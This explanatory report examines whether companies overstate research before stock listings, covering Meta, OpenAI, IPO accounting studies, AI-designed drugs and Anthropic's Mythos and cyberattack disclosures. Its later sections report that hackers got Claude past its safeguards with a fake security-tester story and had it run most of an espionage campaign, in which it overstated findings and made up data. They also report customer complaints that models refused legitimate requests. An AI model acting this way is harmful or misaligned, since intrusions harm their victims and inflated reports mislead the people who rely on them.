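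One of their examples is a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook has struggled with hate speech since it began, so it has presumably tried many remedies. Yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper from the company about a remedy that failed or made things worse. They thought the published attempt was more likely the company's first success than its first attempt, but they had no way to find out.

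Suppose a company tests ten useless remedies, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that one, readers see a single study with a 5% risk of error and cannot know about the other nine. If each remedy had a 10% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

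Bak-Coleman and colleagues accuse Meta, Facebook's owner, of using looser statistical standards for good news. In one study of well-being, its researchers accepted benefits as significant at the 10% level. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election, the researchers estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of a result at least that large by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so they treated the effect as not significant. It would have been significant at the 10% level used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, but Meta's researchers should have applied it to the benefits as well.

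Outsiders rarely detect selective publication because only the company knows everything it tried. Medical researchers must register many trials in advance, but journals that publish technology research seldom ask for this. Most of what the public knows about this comes from leaks, such as the documents on teenagers' mental health that Frances Haugen took from Facebook. Later, four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

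Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that the leaks represent a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but people leak documents because they find them shocking, so leaks are a poor guide to the rest of the files. The article is also mostly about social media and harm, whereas the missing results in the AI cases are more often failures, such as whatever happened to the other 18 reports that Anthropic's agents filed in their search for enzymes.

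Research on harms is also scarce at universities. Strauss and colleagues calculated that 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use, compared with 6% of universities' papers. They blame commercial incentives, but a two-percentage-point gap leaves most of the neglect unexplained. Universities could reply, however, that the companies hold the data they would need.

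### OpenAI's research on jobs

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff page at METR, the AI testing organisation he later joined. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

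OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham left that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But because it had put AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should propose remedies along with bad news, or that it should wait to release bad news until it has a remedy.

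Friedlander's answer and Cunningham's complaint could both be true, because a larger team can publish more papers and still leave out the unwelcome ones. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and made his name in political damage control. That makes the complaint more believable. But the accounts of WIRED's story do not identify any study that OpenAI refused to release. The public evidence is one economist's message, known only second-hand, and statements from anonymous sources.

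Other former employees had complained earlier. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo had spoken of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). He also said that the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what OpenAI considered fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who led the company's policy research, left that October. He wrote that because so many people scrutinised OpenAI's output, it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". OpenAI disbanded his team, which had included an economic research group, according to a second report in Fortune (2024).

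Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, linked the alleged censorship to reports that OpenAI planned to go public at a $1 trillion valuation. The timing fits that link poorly, because Kokotajlo and Brundage were complaining more than a year and a half before the company filed.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI would have held back research on job losses to please future shareholders. A finding that AI will replace many workers could be excellent news for investors, because employers might then pay an AI company part of what they now spend on wages. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work, and his company went on to complete the record IPO. If OpenAI did hold back such research, a better explanation is that it feared regulation and bad publicity, since the finding would be bad news for politicians and voters.

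OpenAI has since published some unwelcome numbers about jobs. In April, two months before filing for an IPO, it released *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which sorted more than 900 occupations by how AI might affect them soon. The report put 18% of American jobs, roughly 27 million, at relatively high risk of automation, and another 24% in occupations where employment may decline. Publishing these figures so close to the filing suggests that OpenAI was not determined to hide bad news about jobs.

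The presentation was much gentler. Richmond wrote that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts", and Axios, which saw the study first, stressed in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) that unemployment had risen less in the high-risk occupations than in those facing the least immediate change. The study estimated two of the framework's main inputs, how far a job needs a human and how demand responds to lower prices, by asking OpenAI's own model GPT-5.4. Its comparison with actual use relied on ChatGPT data that only OpenAI holds. The report also came out four months after the accusations, so it may show that OpenAI responded to them but can't show what the company did before.

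On 8 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme for outside economists to produce "credible, independent evidence". It filed confidentially for its IPO the same day, which may be a coincidence. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered terms including a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but must share intermediate findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path".

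OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for access to sensitive data. The fourth could cover almost anything, including a request to soften a conclusion, and the published terms do not specify what happens if a researcher and OpenAI disagree. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that an outside observer of Meta's election study called a similar arrangement "independence by permission".

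### Before and after an exit

The 2019 count allows a rough comparison between startups that were still private and those that had been bought or had listed. The table uses the figures in MedCity News and Healthcare Dive, with the averages and percentages calculated from them. (The Stanford Daily gives 425 as the total for all 47 companies, but MedCity News lists a separate 413 for the exited group.)

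| | Current unicorns | Exited unicorns |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Papers per company | 23.6 | 14.2 |
| The same without 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 (56%) | 12 (41%) |

Without the two most prolific companies, the groups published almost exactly the same amount. The exited companies did slightly better on citations, but with so few companies the difference could easily be chance. Some had also left the list through a takeover. Stemcentrx, for example, had 16 papers, only one highly cited, when the drug company AbbVie bought it for $10 billion.

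So startups commonly publish nothing long before any listing, and one that has published nothing when it files for an IPO resembles many that have no plans to list. The earlier inequality helps to explain why. The chance of exposure (*p*) is low when a result is unpublished, because hardly anyone can correct a result they have never seen. If *p* is 1% and exposure would cost $5 billion, the expected loss from hiding a bad result is only $50 million. Hiding it is profitable whenever the benefit exceeds $50 million, even for an owner who never intends to sell.

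An IPO could still make companies more or less secretive, but totals like these can't show such a change because they don't include when each paper appeared. Detecting it would require counting the same companies' papers each year, from well before they filed for an IPO until well after they listed, and including the technical reports and blog posts that the 2026 study left out. Even that count would cover only what the companies chose to release.

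## Biotechnology and AI drug companies that went public

Economists have much better data on stock market listings than on AI papers. Companies that go public must publish audited accounts, and many take out patents. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of companies before and after a listing, or compare companies that listed with others that nearly did. Drug developers provide another kind of evidence, because they sell shares on the promise of their research and then have to test it in patients.

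### Flattering accounts and the date insiders can sell

A company's profit can differ from the cash it receives. A company that ships goods in December and gets paid in March can count the sale in December, and it has to estimate how many customers will never pay. Accountants call these adjustments accruals. They are legitimate and usually make the accounts more informative, but an optimistic manager can use them to make a year look better than it was.

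Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, examined 1,649 American companies that went public between 1980 and 1992. They used data from other companies in the same industry to estimate what each company's short-term accruals should have been, given its sales growth. They treated any difference between the actual and estimated accruals as the managers' choice, and sorted the companies into four groups by the size of that difference. They then followed each company's share price for about three years, starting a few months after the end of the financial year in which it listed.

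| Group | Unexplained accruals, as a share of the previous year's assets | Three-year return | Return compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | Below −5% | 38.9% | −7.2 points |
| Second | −5% to 4% | 40.7% | −6.1 points |
| Third | 4% to 18.5% | 35.1% | −11.2 points |
| Most aggressive | Above 18.5% | 14.0% | −37.9 points |

The first three groups differed little, and the buyers who lost out were those who bought into the most aggressive quarter. This supports the critics' premise that later owners pay for inflated claims. But Teoh and colleagues wrote that their evidence does not prove intent, since managers may have believed their own optimism. Most of the flattering accounting was also legal or undetected. Of the 485 companies in the sample that went public between 1980 and 1985, only six appeared on a list of companies caught breaking the reporting rules.

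The study also used annual accounts, so it could not separate the months before the IPO from those after it. Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues (2017), in *When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?*, used quarterly accounts for IPOs between 1990 and 2013 and found no sign of inflated profits in the quarter before the IPO. Profits were inflated about half a year later, in the quarter before the lock-up expired and the quarter when it expired. The inflation later reversed, and companies with high accruals before the expiry did worse than comparable companies over the next three years.

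This is the best evidence that distortion depends on when insiders can sell. The inflation was greatest where large owners and outside directors sold shares and the executives did not. Managers were apparently helping their backers, or trying to keep up demand for the shares when many came onto the market at once. If AI companies behave the same way, checking whether a paper's authors sold their own shares would not reveal the motive.

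Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, because a company that has just raised money may spend it on inventory or offer its customers longer credit, and both raise accruals. Ertimur and colleagues still found the effect after allowing for the money raised, mainly in companies that few analysts followed and that had a low risk of being sued. Anthropic is the opposite kind of company, so the result gives less reason to worry about its accounts than about those of a small AI company that lists without much attention.

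Other researchers found that companies report more cautiously just before an IPO, which they attributed to the scrutiny a prospectus receives. Anthropic's claims about its enzyme fit this finding, since the company was more careful about Claude's autonomy in its prospectus than on its blog. However, a blog post about an enzyme isn't subject to the audits and detailed rules that apply to accounts.

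### More news before a share sale

Companies can also raise their share price by disclosing more information. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, an accounting study, defines "hyping" as using disclosures to inflate prices before selling shares.

*Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) looked for hyping among listed companies that were selling more shares. Starting six months before the offering, these companies disclosed much more than similar companies that were not selling. The increase was greatest in the kinds of news that managers had the most discretion to release, and it tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too. The companies did not issue more forecasts, which securities law discourages before an offering, so they seem to have disclosed more only where they could do so with little legal risk.

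When companies had suddenly started disclosing more, their share prices rose before the offering, fell sharply when it was announced, and kept falling afterwards. Companies that had always disclosed about the same amount had only a small drop at the announcement and nothing unusual later. Lang and Lundholm concluded that hype may have helped companies raise money more cheaply.

The study supports the critics' premise that announcements change what investors will pay. It doesn't show that any of the extra news was false, although a company can still mislead investors by choosing which true news to release. The companies in the study also had a share price to push up, unlike a company preparing to go public.

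In *Explaining the Short- and Long-Term IPO Anomalies in the US by R&D*, Guo, Lev and Shi studied 2,696 American IPOs from 1980 to 1995. The more a company invested in research, the more its IPO tended to be underpriced, meaning that the shares sold for less than the market soon paid for them. Research-heavy companies also did better in the long run. If investors routinely overpaid for science, these companies should have done worse. But spending on research is different from publicising it, and a few companies may oversell their science even if investors undervalue science on average.

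Biotechnology companies also have a good reason to withhold information, because competitors can read the prospectus. Guo, Lev and Zhou (2004), in *Competitive Costs of Disclosure by Biotech IPOs*, measured how much biotechnology companies revealed about their products when they listed, and compared this with how much a competitor might gain from the information. The product's stage of development and its patent protection were among the factors that explained the differences in disclosure. A patent makes openness safer, since a competitor who reads about a protected molecule still can't sell it.

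Companies may therefore withhold details from a prospectus, just as AI companies keep trade secrets, for reasons unrelated to misleading investors. But the study measured how much companies disclosed, not how honestly they did so. It can explain why a company leaves out its methods but not why it overstates its results.

### Bernstein's natural experiment

The effect of a listing on the research itself is harder to determine. Companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough, in which case their next inventions will probably be less impressive whether they list or not. Comparing listed companies with private ones doesn't solve this, because the two groups differ in age, size and ambition.

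In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. The sample covered almost 40,000 patents and nearly 2,000 companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013), who described the study for Stanford's business school. Before filing, the two groups were similar in size, age, research spending and patent quality.

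The comparison could still mislead, because a company might withdraw when its research is going badly, or when it is going so well that the owners would rather keep the company. Bernstein therefore used chance movements in the stock market. After filing, a company spends some months finding out what investors will pay, and it is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls during the first two. These movements have little to do with the quality of any one company's research, so companies that filed in the same year but met different markets are almost like patients randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

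As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of companies that file before a steady market complete their IPO, but 70% of those that file before a fall do. Five years later, the first group's patents have an average quality score of 1.00 and the second group's have 1.08. The market fall changed the decision for only 20% of companies, so the gap of 0.08 must come from them. For those companies, going public lowered the score by 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4.

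The method fails if a falling market harms research in some other way, for example by making money scarce for every technology company. Bernstein tested this by looking at market movements outside the weeks when companies were deciding whether to list. Those movements had no effect on later innovation, as one would expect if the market affected innovation only through the decision to list.

He measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and citations are more common in some fields, so he divided each patent's citations by the average for other patents from the same year and field. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.5 if that average is 8.

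Going public reduced this measure of quality by about 40% over five years, while the number of patents did not change. (In an earlier draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), the figure was 50%.) Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to Andrews. The newly listed companies made up for some of this by buying other companies, whose patents made up almost a third of their total.

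Bernstein favors the explanation that managers of listed companies worry about their jobs and choose projects that are easy to explain to shareholders. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors. He could not rule out that inventors lost interest once they were rich and owned a smaller share of their next inventions. *Going Public* (2015), a study in the Journal of Marketing Research, reached a similar conclusion by counting new products. Companies introduced more products after listing, but the new products were more conservative and less groundbreaking, according to the summary in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015).

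This is strong evidence that a listing changes research. However, Bernstein found less exciting science after a listing, while critics of AI companies fear exaggerated claims about exciting science before one. Both could happen at the same company. His estimate applies only to companies whose decision to list depended on a few weeks of market news. Anthropic would probably have listed in a worse market too, since it had enough demand to price its shares above the proposed range. Patents are also a poor record of what AI laboratories produce, since nobody can patent a mathematical proof, such as one that VP ≠ VNP.

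None of these studies counted scientific papers or clinical trial announcements, so they are indirect evidence of whether listings distort what companies publish. Individual drug companies are a closer comparison.

### Exscientia's first AI-designed drugs

On 30 January 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced in the press release *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma & Exscientia* that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder "created using Artificial Intelligence", had entered a Phase 1 trial. Researchers use this stage mainly to test whether a drug is safe. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, called it "a key milestone in drug discovery". Pharmaphorum's *Exscientia claims world first as AI-created drug enters clinic* reported that the company also claimed a world first.

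The companies said that exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. pharmaphorum made the bigger claim that an "entire project" had taken 12 months instead of five years. Even the original comparison favored the AI, because the 4.5 years was an industry average and Sumitomo already had long experience with the family of receptors that the drug acts on. Its chemists would probably have beaten the average without AI. A more informative measure is the number of compounds made and tested, which was 350 for the partners and is normally about 2,500.

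CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues chemicals, later questioned how new the molecules were. CAS noted that Exscientia had not disclosed their exact structures, so CAS analysts worked from patents and the prospectus. One patent gave data on 38 of the 350 compounds. CAS found that 58% of these 38 had the same basic shape as haloperidol, an existing antipsychotic drug, and another 21% had a shape found in 28 other approved drugs.

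This criticism is fair but limited. The 38 compounds may not be typical of the 350, and a familiar shape can be an advantage if chemists already know that the body tolerates it. Exscientia's claim that AI designed the drug could be true even if the molecule was unoriginal. But the drug closely resembles one from the 1960s, which readers would hardly have expected from news of a milestone in drug discovery.

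The "first" claim came almost 17 months before Exscientia took any formal step towards a listing, so an IPO is a weak explanation for it. The claim grew as the listing approached. On 13 May 2021, when another drug designed with Sumitomo entered trials, Exscientia described what it believed to be "the world's first three clinical molecules created using AI". It filed confidentially for an IPO 39 days later, on 21 June, according to 1stOncology's *Drug discovery platform Exscientia files for a $100 million US IPO*. Renaissance Capital's *Drug discovery platform Exscientia files for a $100 million US IPO* (2021) reported that the company repeated the claim to investors in its public filing of 10 September.

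The SEC declared Exscientia's registration effective on 30 September. The company raised $510.4 million in total, five times the amount in its first public filing. This included $160 million from SoftBank and the Gates Foundation, which bought at $22 a share in a private sale alongside the public offering. Both could afford to hire chemists to check the company's claims, so at least some of the buyers did not have to rely on its press releases.

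In January 2022, about four months after the listing, Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned DSP-1181 because the drug had not met the study's criteria. Hopkins later said that Exscientia's job had been only to design the molecule, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short in the clinic*. There is no evidence that Exscientia knew of the failure when it sold its shares. The timing also doesn't suggest that anyone was protecting insiders. If the standard 180-day lock-up applied, insiders could not have sold until the end of March, two months after the disclosure.

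Exscientia's next update looks more like selective publication. In March, Exscientia (2022) published its results for the previous year with a long list of recent highlights, including a January 2022 deal with the drug company Sanofi but not the loss of DSP-1181 that same month. The company had also changed its standard description of itself. When the share sale closed, it mentioned "the first three AI-designed drug candidates to enter Phase 1", but in March it said only that it had brought AI-designed molecules into trials. Investors could learn of the loss from Sumitomo's announcements but not from Exscientia's update.

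Exscientia had more control over its cancer drug, EXS-21546. In June 2022, it announced that a trial in healthy volunteers had confirmed the drug's intended design and supported a trial in patients. In October 2023, it stopped the patient trial because, based on its modelling, it expected the gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one to be too small. Hopkins insisted that this was a "strategic decision" and not a failed trial, since the full results were not in. He may be right about the term, but two of the three drugs behind the "first three" claim had now been dropped.

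Its competitors did little better. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed to beat a placebo in 2023, and the company's share price plunged. Recursion aimed to find 100 drugs for clinical trials in its first ten years but had four after about a decade. By October 2023, the shares of all three companies had lost at least 75% of their value, a larger fall than for biotechnology shares in general. In August 2024, Recursion agreed to take over Exscientia.

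Only 5% to 10% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, so these failures don't show that the companies lied. The investor Patrick Malone told Endpoints News that anyone who believed ten years of publicity would expect AI to raise that share to 90%, when a realistic improvement was "from 5% to maybe 6% or 7%". Ivan Griffin, a co-founder of BenevolentAI, replied that companies had already shown gains in speed and cost, and that showing a better success rate would inevitably take longest. Both could be right, in which case Exscientia sold shares before anyone could know whether its method produced better drugs.

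### Insilico Medicine and rentosertib

Insilico Medicine had stronger evidence when it listed. Its drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose TNIK, the protein the drug blocks, and to design the molecule. By contrast, DSP-1181 acts on a serotonin receptor that drug companies already knew well.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, by Xu, Ren and colleagues, reported the results of a Phase 2a trial in Nature Medicine in June 2025. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped treatment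 because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

A secondary result attracted the attention. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Existing drugs for this disease slow the loss of lung function but don't usually reverse it, so an improvement would be remarkable.

But the high-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group had 17. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups between about −10 ml and 250 ml, so the drug may improve breathing a lot or not at all. Twelve weeks is also a short time to test a drug for a disease that lasts for years.

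Insilico was already seeking a listing when the paper by Xu, Ren and colleagues appeared, so the prospect of an IPO did not prevent the company from publishing a controlled trial and reporting the uncertainty in its results. A company can still benefit from a favourable early result that it reports honestly, because investors will remember the 98.4 ml figure better than the confidence interval around it.

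Insilico listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025 and raised about HK$2.28 billion (roughly $290 million). In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), it announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage before a company asks for approval. The company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well.

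| | Exscientia | Insilico Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| "First" claimed | AI-designed drug in human trials, January 2020 | Generative AI drug in Phase 3, September 2026 |
| Evidence at listing | Three drugs in Phase 1 | Placebo-controlled Phase 2a trial in 71 patients |
| Listing | Nasdaq, autumn 2021 | Hong Kong, December 2025 |
| Money raised | $510 million, including a private sale | About $290 million |
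| Afterwards | Partner dropped the first drug within about four months | Phase 3 trial began within nine months |

Exscientia raised more money than Insilico despite having weaker evidence, although 2021 was an unusually good year for selling biotechnology shares and Exscientia had several other projects. The comparison also favours Insilico because its drugs are still in trials and nobody yet knows whether they will succeed. Exscientia's drugs were also still in trials in the autumn of 2021.

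The record of other AI-designed drugs gives reason for caution. According to a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised by Dubach, 80% to 90% of them succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a report by the vendor IntuitionLabs, cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which only eight had completed Phase 2.

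### What a drug trial would and would not check at an AI company

Drug companies might be expected to report results much more honestly than AI laboratories, because a regulator decides whether they may sell their products. Unlike AI research, drug development also has trial registers. Companies normally register a trial in advance, so outsiders can see that it existed even if it stops early or produces no results.

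But trials and regulators check only some of what a drug company says. Exscientia claimed that AI had designed DSP-1181 quickly, that the drug had entered a trial, and that it might help patients. The trial tested only the last claim. American approval records don't show whether AI helped to discover a drug, as IntuitionLabs points out, so people can disagree about which drug was the "first AI drug". Endpoints News noted that supporters of AI also credit it with a part in Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which Moderna never marketed as AI-designed.

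A claim about how a drug was discovered is about as hard to check as Anthropic's claim that Claude found its enzyme autonomously, because in both cases the company holds the records. Having a regulator did not make Exscientia more modest about its AI.

The second kind of claim is even safer for the company. DSP-1181 entered a trial in January 2020, and that remained true after Sumitomo abandoned the drug. In the earlier inequality, the chance of a correction (*p*) is almost zero, so announcing such a milestone is worthwhile whether or not the owners plan to sell. AI companies make similar claims when they announce a record benchmark score. These announcements are accurate, but readers assume, without proof, that the result will lead to something useful.

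The two industries differ mainly in their claims about patients. DSP-1181's failure was public within two years of the drug's announcement. Sumitomo had its own shareholders to inform and no particular reason to protect Exscientia's reputation. Most AI announcements, other than machine-checked proofs, have neither an agreed test nor a partner who will report the outcome. Biology is in between, because Anthropic could set a test for its enzyme in advance, but nothing obliges it to report a failed result.

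A drug company's share price also depends far more on any one result than Anthropic's value does. Single pieces of data often determine whether biotechnology shares succeed or fail, according to BioSpace's *AI-Focused Biotech Unicorns Face Chilly Market Where IPOs Aren’t Guaranteed*. It gives the example of bluebird bio, which was worth over $10 billion in 2018 and sold itself for just under $50 million in 2025. A small drug company therefore has more to gain from exaggerating its results, and more to lose when a trial exposes the exaggeration.

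Some AI laboratories are much closer to biotechnology companies. An essay in GeekWire lists twelve, together worth about $127 billion, that have no product on general sale. It calls them "biotech-shaped" because they depend on research that may take a decade and either succeed completely or fail. But biotechnology investors usually pay in instalments, each tied to a scientific result, while investors in these laboratories pay one large sum based on the founders' reputations.

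Paying companies in instalments makes them produce evidence, but it also gives them a reason to declare success. Exscientia's revenue nearly tripled in 2021, mainly because it reached a milestone in its deal with Bristol Myers Squibb. Such payments work well when the payer can inspect the data and refuse to pay, as a large drug company can, but members of the public who buy shares in an IPO pay the full amount upfront.

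GeekWire cites a study of 319 biotechnology IPOs from 1997 to 2016, which together created more than $100 billion for shareholders even though over half the companies failed. Those investors could spread their money over many companies and see from clinical trials which drugs worked. But if one of the twelve laboratories went public before it had a product, its prospectus would consist largely of research claims, and its shareholders might wait years for a test comparable to a clinical trial.

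## What AI companies said about their own models before listing

A drug company that wants to impress investors will exaggerate how well its drug works. An AI company's incentives are less clear when it reports on the dangers of its own models. A model that can break into computer networks is a threat to their owners, but this ability also shows that the model is unusually good with software, which many customers pay for. Critics have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using such warnings as advertising ahead of their share sales. Yet both companies also disclosed their own failures, which are hard to explain as advertising.

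### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, eight weeks before its confidential filing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that it made this decision because of Mythos's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic worried that Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it only to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair software first. The card was 244 pages long and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

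Critics thought the warning was overblown, but they disagreed about why Anthropic had made it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the affair "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This implies that Anthropic believed its own warning, so LeCun was not accusing it of marketing. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" as early as October 2025. He argues that its hidden goal is regulation that would sideline competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. Such a warning would be dishonest, but it would be aimed at lawmakers, and a company that never meant to list could issue one too. Other critics linked the warning to the IPO, suggesting that Mythos was not ready for sale and that Anthropic had published the results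 without the model to excite investors.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found "thousands" of severe flaws that nobody had known about. In *Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*, the technology site Tom's Hardware objected that this claim rested on 198 cases that people had reviewed by hand, many of them in older software or impractical to exploit. If Anthropic drew those cases at random, they are enough to estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about seven percentage points. The objection that many of the flaws hardly mattered is more serious, because Anthropic had called them severe.

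In Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, its model Mythos produced a working attack in 72% of attempts, but nearly always through the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. The test version of the browser also lacked important defences. The 72% figure is true, but someone who saw only that figure would have badly overestimated the danger to people using Firefox.

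### What the British government's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no shares to sell, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

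AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version of Mythos took over the network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, three times, and no model had completed it before.

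So Anthropic was right that Mythos was considerably better at hacking than earlier models, but AISI did not settle whether it was too dangerous to sell. AISI tested the model on networks that no defenders were watching and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to the network, but it could not say whether well-defended companies were at risk.

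The tests also weaken the theory that Mythos was not ready, since AISI had a working model to test in the month of the announcement. But a model can work in a laboratory and still be too expensive to offer to millions of people. If that was Anthropic's real difficulty, it gave up little by withholding the model.

About two months later, Anthropic released Mythos to paying customers with added safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this a routine of "scare, hype, release". He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and noted that some of the people involved, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now run Anthropic. He added that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the Mythos warning.

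The GPT-2 example weakens the link to an IPO, because OpenAI did not file for one until seven years later. Anthropic's rapidly rising revenue at the time is another obvious explanation for the leap in valuation. A company that sincerely believed its model was dangerous would also warn people, then build safeguards, and then release it. Anthropic had announced that plan in April, when it wrote that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy such models safely at scale. Willison, an independent software developer, quoted the passage in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* and found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

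At the start of September, with its prospectus expected within weeks, Anthropic released updated models that interrupted users less often. Interventions on medical and biological questions fell by 85%, and some users could see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Customers had complained that the models refused legitimate requests, so the first safeguards may have been poorly targeted. Or Anthropic may have accepted more risk to please customers before the share sale. Outside testers could find out which by measuring how many real attacks each version blocked.

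### The cyberattack report

Anthropic had faced similar suspicions in November 2025, when it reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack at least 30 organisations. Several of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic called the campaign the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention". The hackers had posed as employees of a security company testing its clients' networks. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the technical steps, while people gave occasional commands, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

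Security researchers raised two objections. One was that AI agents could not yet carry out long attacks without human help, and that the hackers had relied on common tools that defenders know well. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." This objection has not held up well as a general claim about AI, since AISI watched Mythos complete a 32-step attack five months later. But it may have been right about the older model the hackers used. Anthropic itself disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data during the campaign.

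The other objection was that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims or explain how it had detected the attacks or why it blamed China. There are good reasons to protect victims and to avoid teaching hackers how to escape detection. But Anthropic could have shown its full evidence to a few outside investigators and let them publish a verdict, much as it let AISI test Mythos. Without such a review, the claim of a "first" rests on the company's account alone, as did its claims about Claude's autonomy in the enzyme dispute.

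The report is also hard to classify as favourable or unfavourable to Anthropic. Criminals had got around Claude's safeguards with a simple cover story, which is embarrassing for a company that markets itself as careful, but they had also found Claude useful enough to run most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic published this more than six months before it filed for an IPO, so the timing of the filing explains little about the report.

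### A score from a model nobody could buy

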